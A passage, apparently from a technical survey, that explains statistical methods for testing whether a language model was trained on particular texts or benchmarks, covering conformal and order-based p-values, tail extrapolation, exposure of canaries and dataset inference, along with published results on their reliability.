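Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out that the rank test's guarantee on false positives is an average over possible comparison sets. With 99 manuscripts and a 5% threshold, some auditors happen to collect manuscripts with unusually low membership scores, which makes the score cutoff too low. For nine out of ten comparison sets, the actual false positive rate is between about 2% and 9%. An auditor testing thousands of texts against one set may therefore want a stronger guarantee. Bates and colleagues construct larger p-values that are valid for all but a chosen small share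 of comparison sets, which somewhat reduces the test's power.

Sharing a comparison set also makes the p-values of different texts dependent. Fisher's method, a common way to combine p-values into a single test of a collection, assumes they are independent. With three suspect texts for every comparison text, its false positive rate is 20.5% instead of the nominal 5%, and the rate approaches 50% as the number of suspect texts grows. The Mann–Whitney test avoids this error because its standard deviation accounts for both sample sizes.

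Conformal p-values apply the same threshold to easy and hard texts. Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression*, set a separate threshold for each example. They score known non-members with the suspect model, then train a second model to predict, from an example's content, the score that only a share α of similar non-members would exceed. They flag an example if its score reaches this prediction.

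The second model learns by minimising the pinball loss

max{α(q − s), (1 − α)(s − q)}

where q is the predicted threshold and s is the non-member's actual score. With α at 0.01, setting the threshold one unit too low costs 99 times as much as setting it one unit too high. The average cost is lowest when 1% of the scores exceed the threshold.

Bertran and colleagues prove that if the second model minimises the expected loss and can shift all its thresholds by a constant, the false positive rate over all non-members is exactly α. If it can also adjust the thresholds separately for certain groups, such as code and prose, the rate is correct within each group. These guarantees hold only approximately for a model trained on a finite sample. The auditor can still get a valid p-value by computing the difference between score and threshold for the suspect and for fresh non-members, then ranking the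 suspect's difference among theirs.

On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the method did better than LiRA with up to eight reference models. The table gives the precision at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all images | 48.6% | 58.8% | 47.6% |
| LiRA with eight reference models | 83.0% | 96.1% | 94.6% |
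| Quantile regression | 63.0% | 79.6% | 97.5% |

Bertran and colleagues' method did much worse than LiRA on the smaller CIFAR sets, probably because 25,000 images were too few to learn good thresholds from. The auditor doesn't have to know the suspect model's architecture or train copies of it, which would make the method attractive for large language models. But the researchers tested it only on images and tables, and on web text the effect of training may be too small for better thresholds to help much.

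### Testing the order of a benchmark

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, avoid the search for comparison texts by comparing the benchmark with shuffled copies of itself. A benchmark is usually a file of questions, and a model trained on the file may learn their order. If the questions are exchangeable, meaning that any order was equally likely to be published, a model that never trained on the file should assign the published order no higher probability than a shuffled one.

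The basic test has three steps.

1. Join all the questions in their published order and compute the log-probability of the whole sequence.
2. Shuffle the questions m times and compute the log-probability of each shuffled sequence.
3. Compute p = (1 + b) / (1 + m), where b is the number of shuffled sequences at least as probable as the published one.

Every sequence contains the same questions, so their topic, date and difficulty cannot cause a false positive. If the creators shuffled the file before publishing it, the published order is also the kind of random draw that Zhang and colleagues' rank lemma requires.

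The basic test has two drawbacks. First, very small p-values require an enormous number of shuffles. Second, the published order must have a higher probability than nearly all the shuffled ones. Even a contaminated model could give some shuffled orders a higher probability for other reasons, such as two similar questions being next to each other.

Oren and colleagues divide the benchmark into consecutive blocks (shards) and shuffle the questions only within each shard. For each shard, they take the model's log-probability for the published order and subtract its average log-probability for the shuffled orders. A one-sided t-test then checks whether the mean difference across shards is above zero. A small positive difference is enough for a significant result if it is consistent across shards, and the p-value has no fixed lower limit.

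The basic test controls the false positive rate exactly for any number of questions. Oren and colleagues prove only that the sharded version's false positive rate approaches the nominal rate in large samples, assuming independent questions from one distribution and finite variance. Its t-test also reintroduces the errors caused by skew, although comparing the same questions in different orders removes most of the variation in difficulty.

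"Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models" measures the power of its tests on a model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on 20.2 billion tokens, mostly Wikipedia. The training data included ten test sets of 500 to 1,533 questions, each shuffled before insertion to make it exchangeable. The basic test used 100 shuffles, and the sharded test used 50 shards with about 50 shuffles each.

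| Test set | Copies in the training data | Basic p-value | Sharded p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 1 | 0.099 | 0.156 |
| HellaSwag | 1 | 0.485 | 0.478 |
| OpenbookQA | 1 | 0.544 | 0.462 |
| MNLI | 10 | 0.009 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| TruthfulQA | 10 | 0.009 | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Natural Questions | 10 | 0.009 | below 10⁻³⁷ |

The other four sets, with 50 or 100 copies, gave the same p-values as Natural Questions. In a second experiment with one to seven copies, the sharded test detected some sets with two copies and became fairly reliable at about four copies. It worked best with 10 to 20 shards, and more than 25 shuffles per shard helped little.

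Oren and colleagues then tested LLaMA 2, Mistral, Pythia and GPT-2 XL on public benchmarks. Apart from MMLU, a collection of 57 exam-style subject tests, the only result with a p-value below 0.05 was Mistral's on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions (p = 0.001). They warn that correcting for the number of tests would put this result at the boundary of significance. The high p-values for the other benchmarks make it unlikely that the training data contained many verbatim copies of them, but the test could easily have missed a single copy.

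Later results suggest the test can miss more than this. *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024) applied it to models deliberately trained on benchmarks, some of which had been translated. The test flagged only the models trained on the original version of MathQA, a set of mathematics problems, and one LLaMA model trained on a German version of MMLU.

### When the published order is not arbitrary

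The order test's guarantee fails if the published order follows a pattern that a model can recognise without having seen the file, such as questions that are numbered or sorted by topic. *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) describes a subtler case in a standard set of 9,298 handwritten digits. A method designed to have a 5% error rate on exchangeable data had that rate on the first 7,291 digits, but an 8% rate on the last 2,007. When the digits were in random order, the error rate was about 5% throughout.

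Oren and colleagues looked for such patterns with models that could not have trained on the benchmarks. For MMLU, they used GPT-2, which is older than the benchmark, and BioMedLM, which was trained only on biomedical papers. The test flagged 14 of the 57 MMLU files for at least one of these models. They removed those files and combined the p-values of the other 43 by Fisher's method, which gave 0.014 for LLaMA 2 and 0.011 for Mistral. They treat these values only as suggestive, since removing files based on test results breaks the guarantee.

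Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, found both a false alarm and a more plausible detection. They tested four models that answer questions about medical images, using 10,000 shuffles for each p-value. The false alarm was on PathVQA, a set of pathology questions. LLaVA-OneVision had a p-value of 0.002, but BLIP-2, an older general model unlikely to have trained on medical questions, had a p-value of 0.0016. Xu and colleagues attribute both results to the file's grouping of questions by the slide they refer to.

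Qwen2.5-VL had a p-value of 0.0005 on SLAKE, a set of questions about radiology images, while BLIP-2 and a related model, InstructBLIP, had p-values of 0.31 and 0.97. Xu and colleagues conclude that Qwen2.5-VL was probably trained on the benchmark. Its preference disappeared when they put the questions in an arbitrary order, but this would happen whether the preference came from training on SLAKE or from a pattern in the original order. The comparison with other models is better evidence, but it isn't conclusive because a pattern can affect one model and not another. The grouping in PathVQA affected BLIP-2 but not InstructBLIP, which had a p-value of 1.000. A pattern in SLAKE may likewise affect a stronger model without affecting either of the older ones.

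Oren and colleagues recommend that creators shuffle their benchmarks before release and say so publicly, which would remove this doubt. Shuffling before release would not help if a developer shuffled the questions again before training, because the model could then memorise every question without learning the published order. The order test also does not detect training on paraphrases or on the sources the questions came from.

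*Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need* (2024) examines the order of the answer options within each question, which stays the same if the developer shuffles only the questions. A question with four options has 24 possible orders. If the published order is arbitrary, a model that was not trained on the question should rank it as the most probable about 1 time in 24. Many questions list numbers from smallest to largest, however, so their order is not arbitrary. If the developer may have shuffled the options too, the method looks for any order whose probability is an outlier among the 24. The outlier threshold does not by itself guarantee a false positive rate.

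A developer who randomly shuffled her training data can use the order as evidence that someone else built a model from hers. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tests whether the other model's behaviour is related to the order in which her model was trained on the texts. If the other model is independent of hers, every order is equally likely, so any statistic gives an exact p-value. The developer must have kept a record of the order.

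## Extreme-value methods and very small error rates

A rank-based (conformal) p-value computed from n comparison texts can't be lower than 1/(n + 1). With 1,000 texts the minimum is about 0.001, no matter how much more extreme the suspect text's score is than the comparison scores. Counting errors directly has a similar limit. A test that makes no false positives on 1,000 independent non-members could still have a false positive rate of 0.3%, because a test with that rate would make none about 5% of the time.

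Accusations may require a much lower error rate. Suppose a publisher tests 10,000 books and wants at most a 5% chance of making at least one false accusation. The simplest way to ensure this is to test each book at an error rate of 0.05/10,000, or 5 × 10⁻⁶. The rank formula then requires about 200,000 comparison texts.

Even a false positive rate of 1% is hard to set accurately with 1,000 non-members. In *Frequency-Domain Membership Inference Does Not Beat Confidence Thresholding* (Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki, 2026), one score detected 6.5% of an image classifier's members at that rate and another detected 2.1%. They warn against preferring the first score on this basis, because the threshold depends on only ten images. If an auditor sets her threshold at the tenth-highest of 1,000 non-member scores, the actual false positive rate will usually be between 0.5% and 1.7%.

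Extreme-value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes, such as floods and very large insurance claims. An auditor can use it to estimate the probability of values more extreme than any in her data, but the estimate depends on an assumption about the shape of the distribution's tail.

### Fitting the tail

The usual technique is the peaks-over-threshold method.

1. Choose a high threshold u and count the comparison texts that score above it. Call this number N_u.
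2. Subtract u from each of those scores to get the excesses.
3. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the excesses. It has a scale σ and a shape ξ.
4. For a suspect text with score x, compute

p(x) = (N_u / n) × (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The first factor is the share of comparison texts above the threshold. The second estimates the probability that a text above the threshold scores at least x. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy. If ξ is zero, the second factor becomes exp(−(x − u)/σ) and the tail is exponential. If ξ is negative, no score can exceed u by more than σ/|ξ|.

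The choice of distribution has a theoretical basis. According to *On Tail Decay Rate Estimation of Loss Function Distributions* (2023), statisticians proved in the 1970s that, for a wide range of distributions, excesses over a threshold approach a generalised Pareto distribution as the threshold rises. The theorem does not specify how high the threshold must be.

The simplest way to fit the distribution, given in *Faster permutation inference in brain imaging*, uses only the mean ȳ and the variance s² of the excesses. With the sign of ξ used here, the estimates are

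ξ = (1 − ȳ²/s²) / 2 and σ = ȳ(1 + ȳ²/s²) / 2

If the mean and variance are both 1, ξ is 0 and σ is 1. If the mean is 1.25 and the variance is 2.60, σ is still 1 but ξ is 0.2. Statisticians often prefer maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed excesses most probable.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 comparison texts score above the threshold, σ is 1, and the suspect text's score exceeds the threshold by 5. The p-value then depends heavily on ξ.

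| ξ | p-value |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.1 | 8.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.2 | 1.6 × 10⁻³ |

The comparison texts provide little evidence about which row is right. The probability that none of the 1,000 texts scores as high as the suspect is 71% when ξ is 0 and 21% when ξ is 0.2. The last p-value is larger than the 0.001 that the rank formula would give, so fitting the tail does not always strengthen the evidence.

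The auditor also has to fit the correct tail. If her score is the negative loss, that tail consists of texts with unusually low loss, such as boilerplate, and it ends at zero. The very hard texts that make losses skewed are in the other tail.

### How uncertain the extrapolation is

A low threshold includes ordinary scores that need not follow a Pareto distribution, while a high one leaves too few excesses to estimate ξ. *permApprox* (Peschel, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2026) automates the choice for permutation tests. It starts with the top 25% of values, or at least 250 of them, and raises the threshold until the fit passes an Anderson–Darling test at three candidate thresholds in a row. This test measures how far the data depart from a fitted distribution and gives extra weight to the tails. If no threshold passes, the software returns the ordinary rank-based p-value.

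With many excesses, the maximum-likelihood estimate of ξ has a standard error of about (1 + ξ)/√N_u. For 50 excesses and an estimate of 0, the 95% interval runs from −0.28 to 0.28. Across that interval, the p-value in the example ranges from zero to 0.2% if σ stays at 1. Errors in σ and ξ partly offset each other, but a first-order calculation that includes both still leaves the p-value uncertain by a factor of about 12 in either direction. To estimate ξ to within 0.05, the auditor would need about 1,500 excesses, or 30,000 comparison texts if she counts the top 5% as excesses.

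A fitted tail can pass a goodness-of-fit test even when the estimate of its shape is imprecise. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) fitted Pareto tails to the toxicity scores of text written by language models. With 2,000 prompts and 100 excesses, the shape parameter ξ was 0.69 for one model and 0.97 after Zhou added noise to its inputs. Both fits passed the Anderson–Darling test. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, so the apparent effect of the noise almost disappeared.

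Zhou's study also shows two ways to get a misleading answer. When Zhou compared pairs of models at five thresholds, one pair seemed to have different tails at only one of them. An auditor who tries several thresholds and reports the smallest p-value can be misled in the same way, so she should fix her rule for choosing a threshold before she scores the suspect text. The scale of the scores can also mislead. Toxicity scores lie between 0 and 1, and the initial fits gave values of ξ from 0.9 to 1.2 for four models, which would indicate very heavy tails. After a logit transformation, and with a higher threshold, all four estimates were between −0.18 and 0. A rank-based p-value would have been the same on either scale.

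*Perturbation-based Inference for Extreme Value Index* (2025) identifies two main difficulties in estimating ξ: choosing the threshold and the lack of accurate intervals in finite samples. Even an accurate interval for ξ assumes that the Pareto shape continues beyond the data. Suppose one non-member in 2,000 is a standard licence with an extremely low loss. A sample of 1,000 comparison texts has a 61% chance of containing no such licence, in which case the fitted tail does not account for them. The auditor might then report a p-value of 10⁻⁶ for a text that scores no higher than these licences, when the true value is at least 5 × 10⁻⁴.

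The result is therefore an estimate based on a model of the tail, while the rank-based p-value is exact under exchangeability. To confirm directly, with 95% confidence, that a test's false positive rate is below 10⁻⁵, the auditor would need about 300,000 new non-members with no false positives among them. With that many texts, she could use ranks instead of the tail model.

### Evidence from language-model losses

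No published study appears to have checked whether a Pareto tail gives accurate false positive rates for membership scores on language models. The closest evidence is in an appendix to Zhou's paper. Zhou scored completions from four models by their average loss under one of the four, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The Anderson–Darling test rejected the Pareto distribution for every model at the 95th, 97th and 99th percentiles.

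This is discouraging but not decisive, because Zhou fitted the high-loss tail, whereas a membership test needs the low-loss one, and used short completions rather than documents. With more than 1,400 excesses per model at the lowest threshold, Zhou's test can also detect departures too small to matter much for a p-value. Zhou did not measure how wrong the extrapolated probabilities would have been.

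An auditor also cannot reuse a value of ξ from another kind of model, because the shape of the loss distribution ranges from heavy-tailed in the image classifiers that Dodd and colleagues studied to nearly symmetric in GPT-2.

Even an accurate estimate of the tail controls only false positives. Members are sometimes no more likely than non-members to have extreme scores, as with the largest drops in token loss that Chen and colleagues measured after fine-tuning. The test then has no power, even if a perfect fit makes it valid.

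### Extrapolating permutation p-values

Tail fitting has a stronger justification in permutation tests, because the auditor could compute the correct p-value by going through every possible relabelling if she had enough time. *Fewer permutations, more accurate P-values* (Knijnenburg, Wessels and colleagues, 2009) proposed fitting a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest values of the test statistic from a limited number of relabellings. The auditor can check the resulting p-value by drawing more relabellings, which takes computing time but no new texts.

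According to the later software paper *EPEPT* by Knijnenburg, Lin and colleagues (2011), counting alone needs about 10/P relabellings to estimate a p-value of P well, so a p-value of one in a million takes ten million. If at least ten relabellings exceed the observed statistic, the software uses counting. If fewer do, it fits the tail, provided it has at least 1,000 relabellings and the fit passes a test. The 100 shuffles that Oren and colleagues used in their basic test of question order would be too few for this tail fit.

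The main danger is a p-value of exactly zero, which no correction for multiple testing can fix. When the estimate of ξ is negative, the fitted tail ends at a finite point, and the p-value is zero if the observed statistic lies beyond it, as in the first row of the table above. Peschel and colleagues simulated a t-test on two groups whose means differed by one standard deviation. With 50 observations per group and 1,000 relabellings, the 2009 method returned zero in nearly half of the trials, although the correct p-value was typically around one in a million. With larger groups it returned zero almost every time.

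Cubing the statistics, as the 2009 paper suggested, prevented most of the zeros but made the p-values much too large. Peschel and colleagues instead force the fitted tail to extend some distance past the observed statistic. Their p-values were never zero and were the closest to correct overall, but they became increasingly too large as the groups grew. They chose the formula for that distance by simulation, so the p-value for a very extreme statistic depends partly on their tuning.

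None of these methods corrects for a distribution shift, and when there is one, a better estimate of the tail can make a wrong conclusion look more certain.

### Exposure

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, met the resolution limit while testing whether models memorise canaries, the random strings that a tester inserts into training data. They rank the canary among all strings of the same format by how probable the model finds them, and define

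exposure = log₂|R| − log₂(rank)

where |R| is the number of possible strings. Rank divided by |R| is the p-value from the rank lemma of Zhang and colleagues, so exposure is the negative base-2 logarithm of a p-value. An exposure of 10 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.001. If the developer never trained on the canary and the tester drew it uniformly at random, an exposure of 10 or more has a probability of at most 1 in 1,024.

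In one experiment, Carlini and colleagues added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to a small collection of financial news and trained a character-level model on it. They scored all one billion nine-digit numbers, and the inserted number ranked first, which gives the maximum exposure of 29.9. The model assigned it about 15 times the probability of the runner-up, which differed from it by one digit.

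Scoring every candidate takes a lot of computation, and for longer canaries it is impossible. One canary, for example, consisted of eight words drawn from a vocabulary of 267,735, which allows about 2¹⁴⁴ combinations. A tester can score a random sample of candidates, but if the canary scores better than all 1,000 in her sample, she learns only that its exposure is probably around 10 or higher.

Carlini and colleagues therefore fitted a skew-normal distribution, a normal curve with an added parameter for asymmetry, to the candidates' log-perplexities. Log-perplexity is a string's total loss in bits. The area under the curve to the left of the canary's log-perplexity estimates the share of candidates with a lower log-perplexity than the canary. This method fits the whole distribution and relies on the fitted curve being accurate in the tail, whereas peaks-over-threshold fits only the tail.

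They report that the curve matched the billion measured values almost perfectly, and that a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on a million samples did not reject it (p > 0.1). This test is a weak check on the tail, because with a million samples it would miss a gap of 0.001 between the cumulative curves. The true share of better candidates could therefore be one in a thousand when the fitted curve gives one in a billion.

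The estimated exposure can also exceed log₂|R|, the maximum true exposure. Carlini and colleagues consider this useful because it distinguishes a canary that barely ranks first from one that is far ahead. However, the random draw does not justify treating the excess as additional evidence of training. An estimated exposure of 40 would correspond to a p-value near 10⁻¹², but a random draw from a billion candidates cannot support a p-value below 10⁻⁹.

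The measure was practical enough to use on Smart Compose, Google's commercial tool for completing sentences in emails, which was trained on billions of word sequences. Carlini and colleagues found that a canary inserted into the training data 10,000 times reached an exposure of only about 10, and canaries inserted very rarely had negligible exposure. Researchers still use the measure for other kinds of data. For example, *Secrets Everywhere* (2026) applies it to models that predict people's movements.

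### Distances between generated and training records

*PRIVET* (Szatkownik, Decelle and colleagues, 2025) applies extreme-value theory to a model's outputs instead of its losses, to test whether a generated record, such as a synthetic genome, is suspiciously close to a real one from the training set. The distance to the nearest of many records is a minimum, and the theory predicts that the smallest such distances follow one of a few standard distributions.

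PRIVET measures the distance from each training record to its nearest neighbour in the training set and fits a Weibull or Gumbel distribution to the lower tail. It then measures how far each generated record is from its nearest training record. If F(u) is the fitted probability of a distance below u, the probability that the r-th smallest of M distances falls below u is

P = 1 − Σ (M choose q) F(u)^q (1 − F(u))^(M−q), summed over q from 0 to r − 1

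For example, if F(u) is 10⁻⁵ and the model generates 1,000 records, the chance that at least one comes that close by luck is about 1%. PRIVET repeats the calculation with a held-out test set. A record that is improbably close to the training data but not to the test data is probably a leak.

Szatkownik and colleagues tested this on 5,004 human genetic sequences, which they divided equally into training, test and pretend synthetic sets. They copied parts of training sequences into a tenth of the synthetic ones. When the copied share was at least 20%, PRIVET detected about as many of the altered sequences as an existing method did, with fewer false positives. They also tested it on images, planting distorted copies of training pictures. PRIVET detected no leaks when there were none, and its estimated number of leaks closely followed the true number for two of the four distortions.

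The fitted curves matched held-out distances within the range used for fitting. Below that range, where the method extrapolates, some datasets deviated from the curve, with the largest deviations in the genetic sequences and a set of celebrity portraits. The calculation also treats the distances as independent, although they share one training set.

An auditor cannot use PRIVET in place of a test on losses. PRIVET needs the training set, which auditors usually lack, and it detects only records that the model comes close to reproducing under the chosen measure of distance. Training on a text can lower the model's loss on it even if the model never generates anything like it. Szatkownik and colleagues therefore say that a finding of no leaks does not certify privacy.

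### A few members among many documents

Very small p-values matter most when an auditor suspects that a few documents in a large collection were in the training data. Suppose one document out of 10,000 scores six standard deviations above the non-member mean and the others are ordinary non-members. That document raises the average score by only 0.06 standard errors, so a test of the average will almost certainly miss it. The minimum p-value test instead rejects the null hypothesis for the whole collection if the smallest p-value, times the number of documents, is below the significance level. If scores are normally distributed, the document's p-value is 10⁻⁹, which becomes 10⁻⁵ when multiplied by 10,000.

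Higher criticism looks for a moderate surplus of small p-values. The name comes from a story by the statistician John Tukey, in which a young psychologist is proud that 11 of 250 tests were significant at the 5% level, until a colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, extended Tukey's comparison from the 5% level to a whole range of levels:

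HC = max over i of √m (i/m − p₍ᵢ₎) / √(p₍ᵢ₎(1 − p₍ᵢ₎))

where m is the number of documents and p₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest p-value. For each i, the formula compares the share of p-values that are at most p₍ᵢ₎ with the share expected by chance, in standard deviations.

One of Donoho and Jin's simulations has a million normal scores, of which 1,000 have a mean of 2.04 instead of 0. The average of all the scores should be 2.04 standard errors above zero, which is suggestive but not strong evidence. The minimum p-value test would reject at the 5% level only about 40% of the time, because few of the 1,000 stand out from the most extreme of the other 999,000. But about 44 scores should exceed 4.07, compared with 23 by chance. That surplus is 4.3 standard deviations, and by Donoho and Jin's approximation higher criticism needs about 3.5 to reject. The surplus is easiest to detect at twice the mean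 of the unusual scores, where both kinds are rare but the unusual ones make up a much larger share.

Donoho and Jin prove which method works best as the number of documents, m, grows. If the number of members is well above √m, an average can detect them even when each one's signal is weak. Between about m^(1/4) and √m, higher criticism can detect weaker signals than the minimum p-value can, and Fisher's method of pooling p-values fails. Below m^(1/4), the minimum p-value does as well as higher criticism. For 10,000 documents, the two boundaries are 100 and 10 members, though these are only rough guides in a finite sample.

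The higher criticism statistic also has a heavy tail. About 1% of the time, the smallest of the m p-values is 1/(100m) or less by chance, and that document alone raises the statistic to about 10 or more. Donoho and Jin therefore recommend a version that ignores p-values below 1/m. *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text* (2023) applies higher criticism to language-model losses to find a few sentences that a person has edited. It computes a p-value for each sentence from its loss under GPT-2.

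Both methods are limited by the resolution of the p-values when applied to training data. With 1,000 comparison texts, the smallest possible p-value for a single document is about 0.001, and multiplying it by 10,000 documents gives 10. A permutation test based on the highest score in the collection has the same problem. With m suspect and n comparison texts, the highest score falls in the suspect set by chance with probability m/(m + n), so an auditor with 1,000 suspect documents needs 19,000 comparison texts to reach a p-value of 0.05. Tail fitting could provide smaller p-values, but the minimum p-value test would then depend entirely on the least reliable part of the fit.

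The members' scores must also be far from those of typical non-members. In the OLMo 2 experiment, training once on a document lowered its loss by 0.022, which is only 0.04 standard deviations if the standard deviation of losses between documents is 0.5. Neither method can find a handful of members among thousands of documents when the signal is this weak. They are better suited to documents that the developer repeated many times, or to scores from which a good reference model has removed most of the variation in difficulty.

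## Comparing a suspect dataset with held-out data

No single membership score works on every kind of text. In *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024), Maini, Jia and colleagues found that a score based on small changes to the wording had an AUC of 0.70 on philosophy papers from the Pile but only 0.32 on biomedical abstracts. They therefore compute many scores, weight them using a regression, and compare the whole suspect dataset with held-out texts.

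### How LLM Dataset Inference works

The test needs a suspect set of texts and a held-out set from the same distribution that the model has never seen. The held-out set could be an author's unpublished drafts. A third party, such as a court, would run the test with access to the model's loss.

1. Split each set at random into halves A and B.
2. Compute 52 membership scores for every text. They include the loss, Min-K%, the zlib ratio, comparisons with four reference models, and the change in loss after adding typos or replacing words with synonyms.
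3. Using only the A halves, fit a linear regression that predicts 0 for suspect texts and 1 for held-out texts.
4. Apply the fitted weights to the B halves, which gives each text a single number. Use a one-sided t-test to check whether the suspect texts have the lower average, and reject the null hypothesis if p is below 0.1.

The halves must be separate because a regression can find a difference where none exists. Suppose the model has seen neither set and the 52 scores have nothing to do with which set a text belongs to. Each score still differs slightly between the sets by chance, and the regression combines these differences using the weights that best separate the sets. A test on the same texts would give a t-statistic of about √52, or 7.2, however many texts there are, with a p-value below 10⁻¹². Many of the 52 scores are nearly identical, but even ten unrelated ones would give a t-statistic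 of about 3.2 and a p-value below 0.001. Weights fitted to chance differences would not help separate new texts.

The regression also determines which direction of difference counts as evidence. If suspect texts in the A halves have a higher loss than held-out texts, the regression reverses the sign of the loss's weight. The test can then reject because the suspect texts are harder to predict, even though training would make them easier to predict. The test therefore responds to any consistent difference between the two sets, which makes it very sensitive to a poor held-out set.

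### Results on the Pile

Maini and colleagues tested Pythia's 12-billion-parameter model on 20 parts of the Pile, using 1,000 training texts and 1,000 held-out texts from each. The p-value was below 0.001 for 19 parts and 0.01 for the other, PubMed Central. About 100 texts were enough for a p-value below 0.1 on more than half of the parts. Detection was easier with larger models and with models whose training data contained duplicates.

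To look for false positives, they divided each held-out portion into two sets of 500 texts and tested one against the other. The lowest of the 20 p-values was 0.58, and 17 were 1.00 after rounding. Ordinary p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1 here, with about two of the 20 below 0.1. These are so high because Maini and colleagues repeat the test with ten random splits and combine the results as

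p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₁₀)

The combined p-value is never lower than the highest of the ten, so combining them doesn't raise the false positive rate, even though the splits share texts. If all ten are 0.5, for example, the combined value is 0.999. The threshold of 0.1 is also stricter than it looks, because ten equal p-values would each have to be about 0.01 to reach it.

To deal with extreme scores, Maini and colleagues standardise each score and replace the highest and lowest 2.5% of values with the mean before fitting the regression. Before the t-test, they discard the highest and lowest 2.5% of the combined numbers. If those numbers are normally distributed, discarding the extremes makes the standard error about 11% too small, and a single test at a nominal 10% level would have a false positive rate of about 13%.

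They compared six ways of handling outliers. Three produced false positives on the held-out sets, with p-values of 0.03 to 0.05 for books and patents. They recommend a version that produced none, but they judged all six on the same 20 pairs of sets, so that result is not an independent estimate of the version's error rate.

### A false positive on one author's posts

Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, tried the test on what should have been an easy case. They shuffled 1,400 posts by one blogger, fine-tuned a small Pythia model on 450 of them, and split the rest into a "suspect" set and a held-out set. The model had seen neither set, but the p-value was 0.002 with five passages from each post and below 0.001 with 10 to 25.

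Zhao and colleagues blame a slight difference in content between the two sets, which a text classifier detected with an AUC of only 0.52 to 0.59. But they had assigned the posts at random, so the posts were exchangeable and a valid test would rarely have rejected the null hypothesis. The probable cause is that the t-test treats passages from the same post as independent. If passages from the same post also landed in both A and B, the regression could learn features of particular posts in A that recur in B. An auditor should therefore put all passages from a post in the same half.

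### Generating the held-out set

Most owners have no suitable held-out texts, so Zhao and colleagues generate them. Their first attempts failed. When GPT-4 paraphrased the suspect texts, a classifier distinguished the paraphrases from the originals with an AUC of 0.99, partly because words like "remarkable" and "moreover" were much more common in the paraphrases. Their final method, post-hoc dataset inference, reduced the AUC to 0.52.

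1. Cut the suspect documents into passages of at most 64 tokens and shuffle them.
2. Fine-tune a generator, Llama 3 8B, on some of the passages.
3. Divide each remaining passage into a beginning and an ending, and have the generator write a new ending. The real endings become the suspect set and the synthetic ones the held-out set.
4. Train one classifier to tell real from synthetic endings using only the text. Train a second one that also receives membership scores from the suspect model.
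5. On new pairs of endings, test whether the second classifier separates real from synthetic better than the first.

For each pair, the test computes

D = [c₂(synthetic) − c₂(real)] − [c₁(synthetic) − c₁(real)]

where c₁ and c₂ are the probabilities of being synthetic according to the text-only and the combined classifier. If the text-only classifier gives 0.52 to the synthetic ending and 0.48 to the real one, and the combined classifier gives 0.56 and 0.45, D is 0.07. A t-test then checks whether the average D is above zero. Without this comparison, the original form of dataset inference rejected for members and non-members alike.

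Generated text is usually simpler than human writing, so it tends to have a lower loss. An unrestricted regression could treat this difference as evidence of training by giving the loss a negative weight. Zhao and colleagues prevent this by forcing all weights to be positive, so only differences in the direction training would cause can count.

The method replaces exchangeability with the assumption that adding membership scores improves the text-only classifier only if the model was trained on the text. This may be false, because a language model's loss also carries a lot of information about the text itself. The text-only classifier is a two-layer network trained on 2,000 examples. If a large model's loss reflects unnatural wording that this network does not detect, a developer who never trained on the text could fail the test.

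Zhao and colleagues tested a Pythia model with one billion parameters on 16 parts of the Pile. The p-values were at most 0.04 for member sets and at least 0.06 for non-member sets, so all 32 verdicts were correct at their threshold of 0.05. But four of the 16 non-member sets had p-values between 0.06 and 0.09. The combined classifier's AUC on those four was 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points higher than the text-only classifier's, although the model had not been trained on them.

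### Tests on 25 models

Pythia and the Pile are unusually convenient because the Pile has large random held-out portions. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested both methods on benchmark-sized datasets and on models trained in several stages. The 25 models had up to 27 billion parameters and included Pythia, OLMo 2, seven medical models and eleven Polish models from the PLLuM family.

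CoDeC (Contamination Detection via Context) needs no held-out set. It measures how well a model predicts a text, first alone and then after another text from the same dataset. If the dataset is new to the model, the extra text usually helps by showing the format and vocabulary. If the model has already learned the dataset, the extra text helps little and may make the prediction worse. The CoDeC score is the share of texts that the model predicts worse with the extra text. A dataset counts as contaminated if its score is above 0.8 and clean if it is below 0.6. Scores in between are inconclusive.

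Of 335 evaluations, 201 gave the correct answer. Inconclusive results count as incorrect.

| Models and data | LLM Dataset Inference | Post-hoc dataset inference | CoDeC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, parts of the Pile | 28 of 32 | 12 of 32 | 16 of 32 |
| OLMo 2, benchmarks | 12 of 18 | 13 of 15 | 9 of 18 |
| Medical models, exam questions | 18 of 28 | not tested | 11 of 28 |
| Polish models, post-training data | 47 of 66 | not tested | 35 of 66 |
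| Total | 105 of 144 | 25 of 47 | 71 of 144 |

The overall share of correct answers, 60%, is lower than the 66% an auditor would have achieved by always answering "not trained", because the model had not been trained on the data in 220 of the 335 evaluations.

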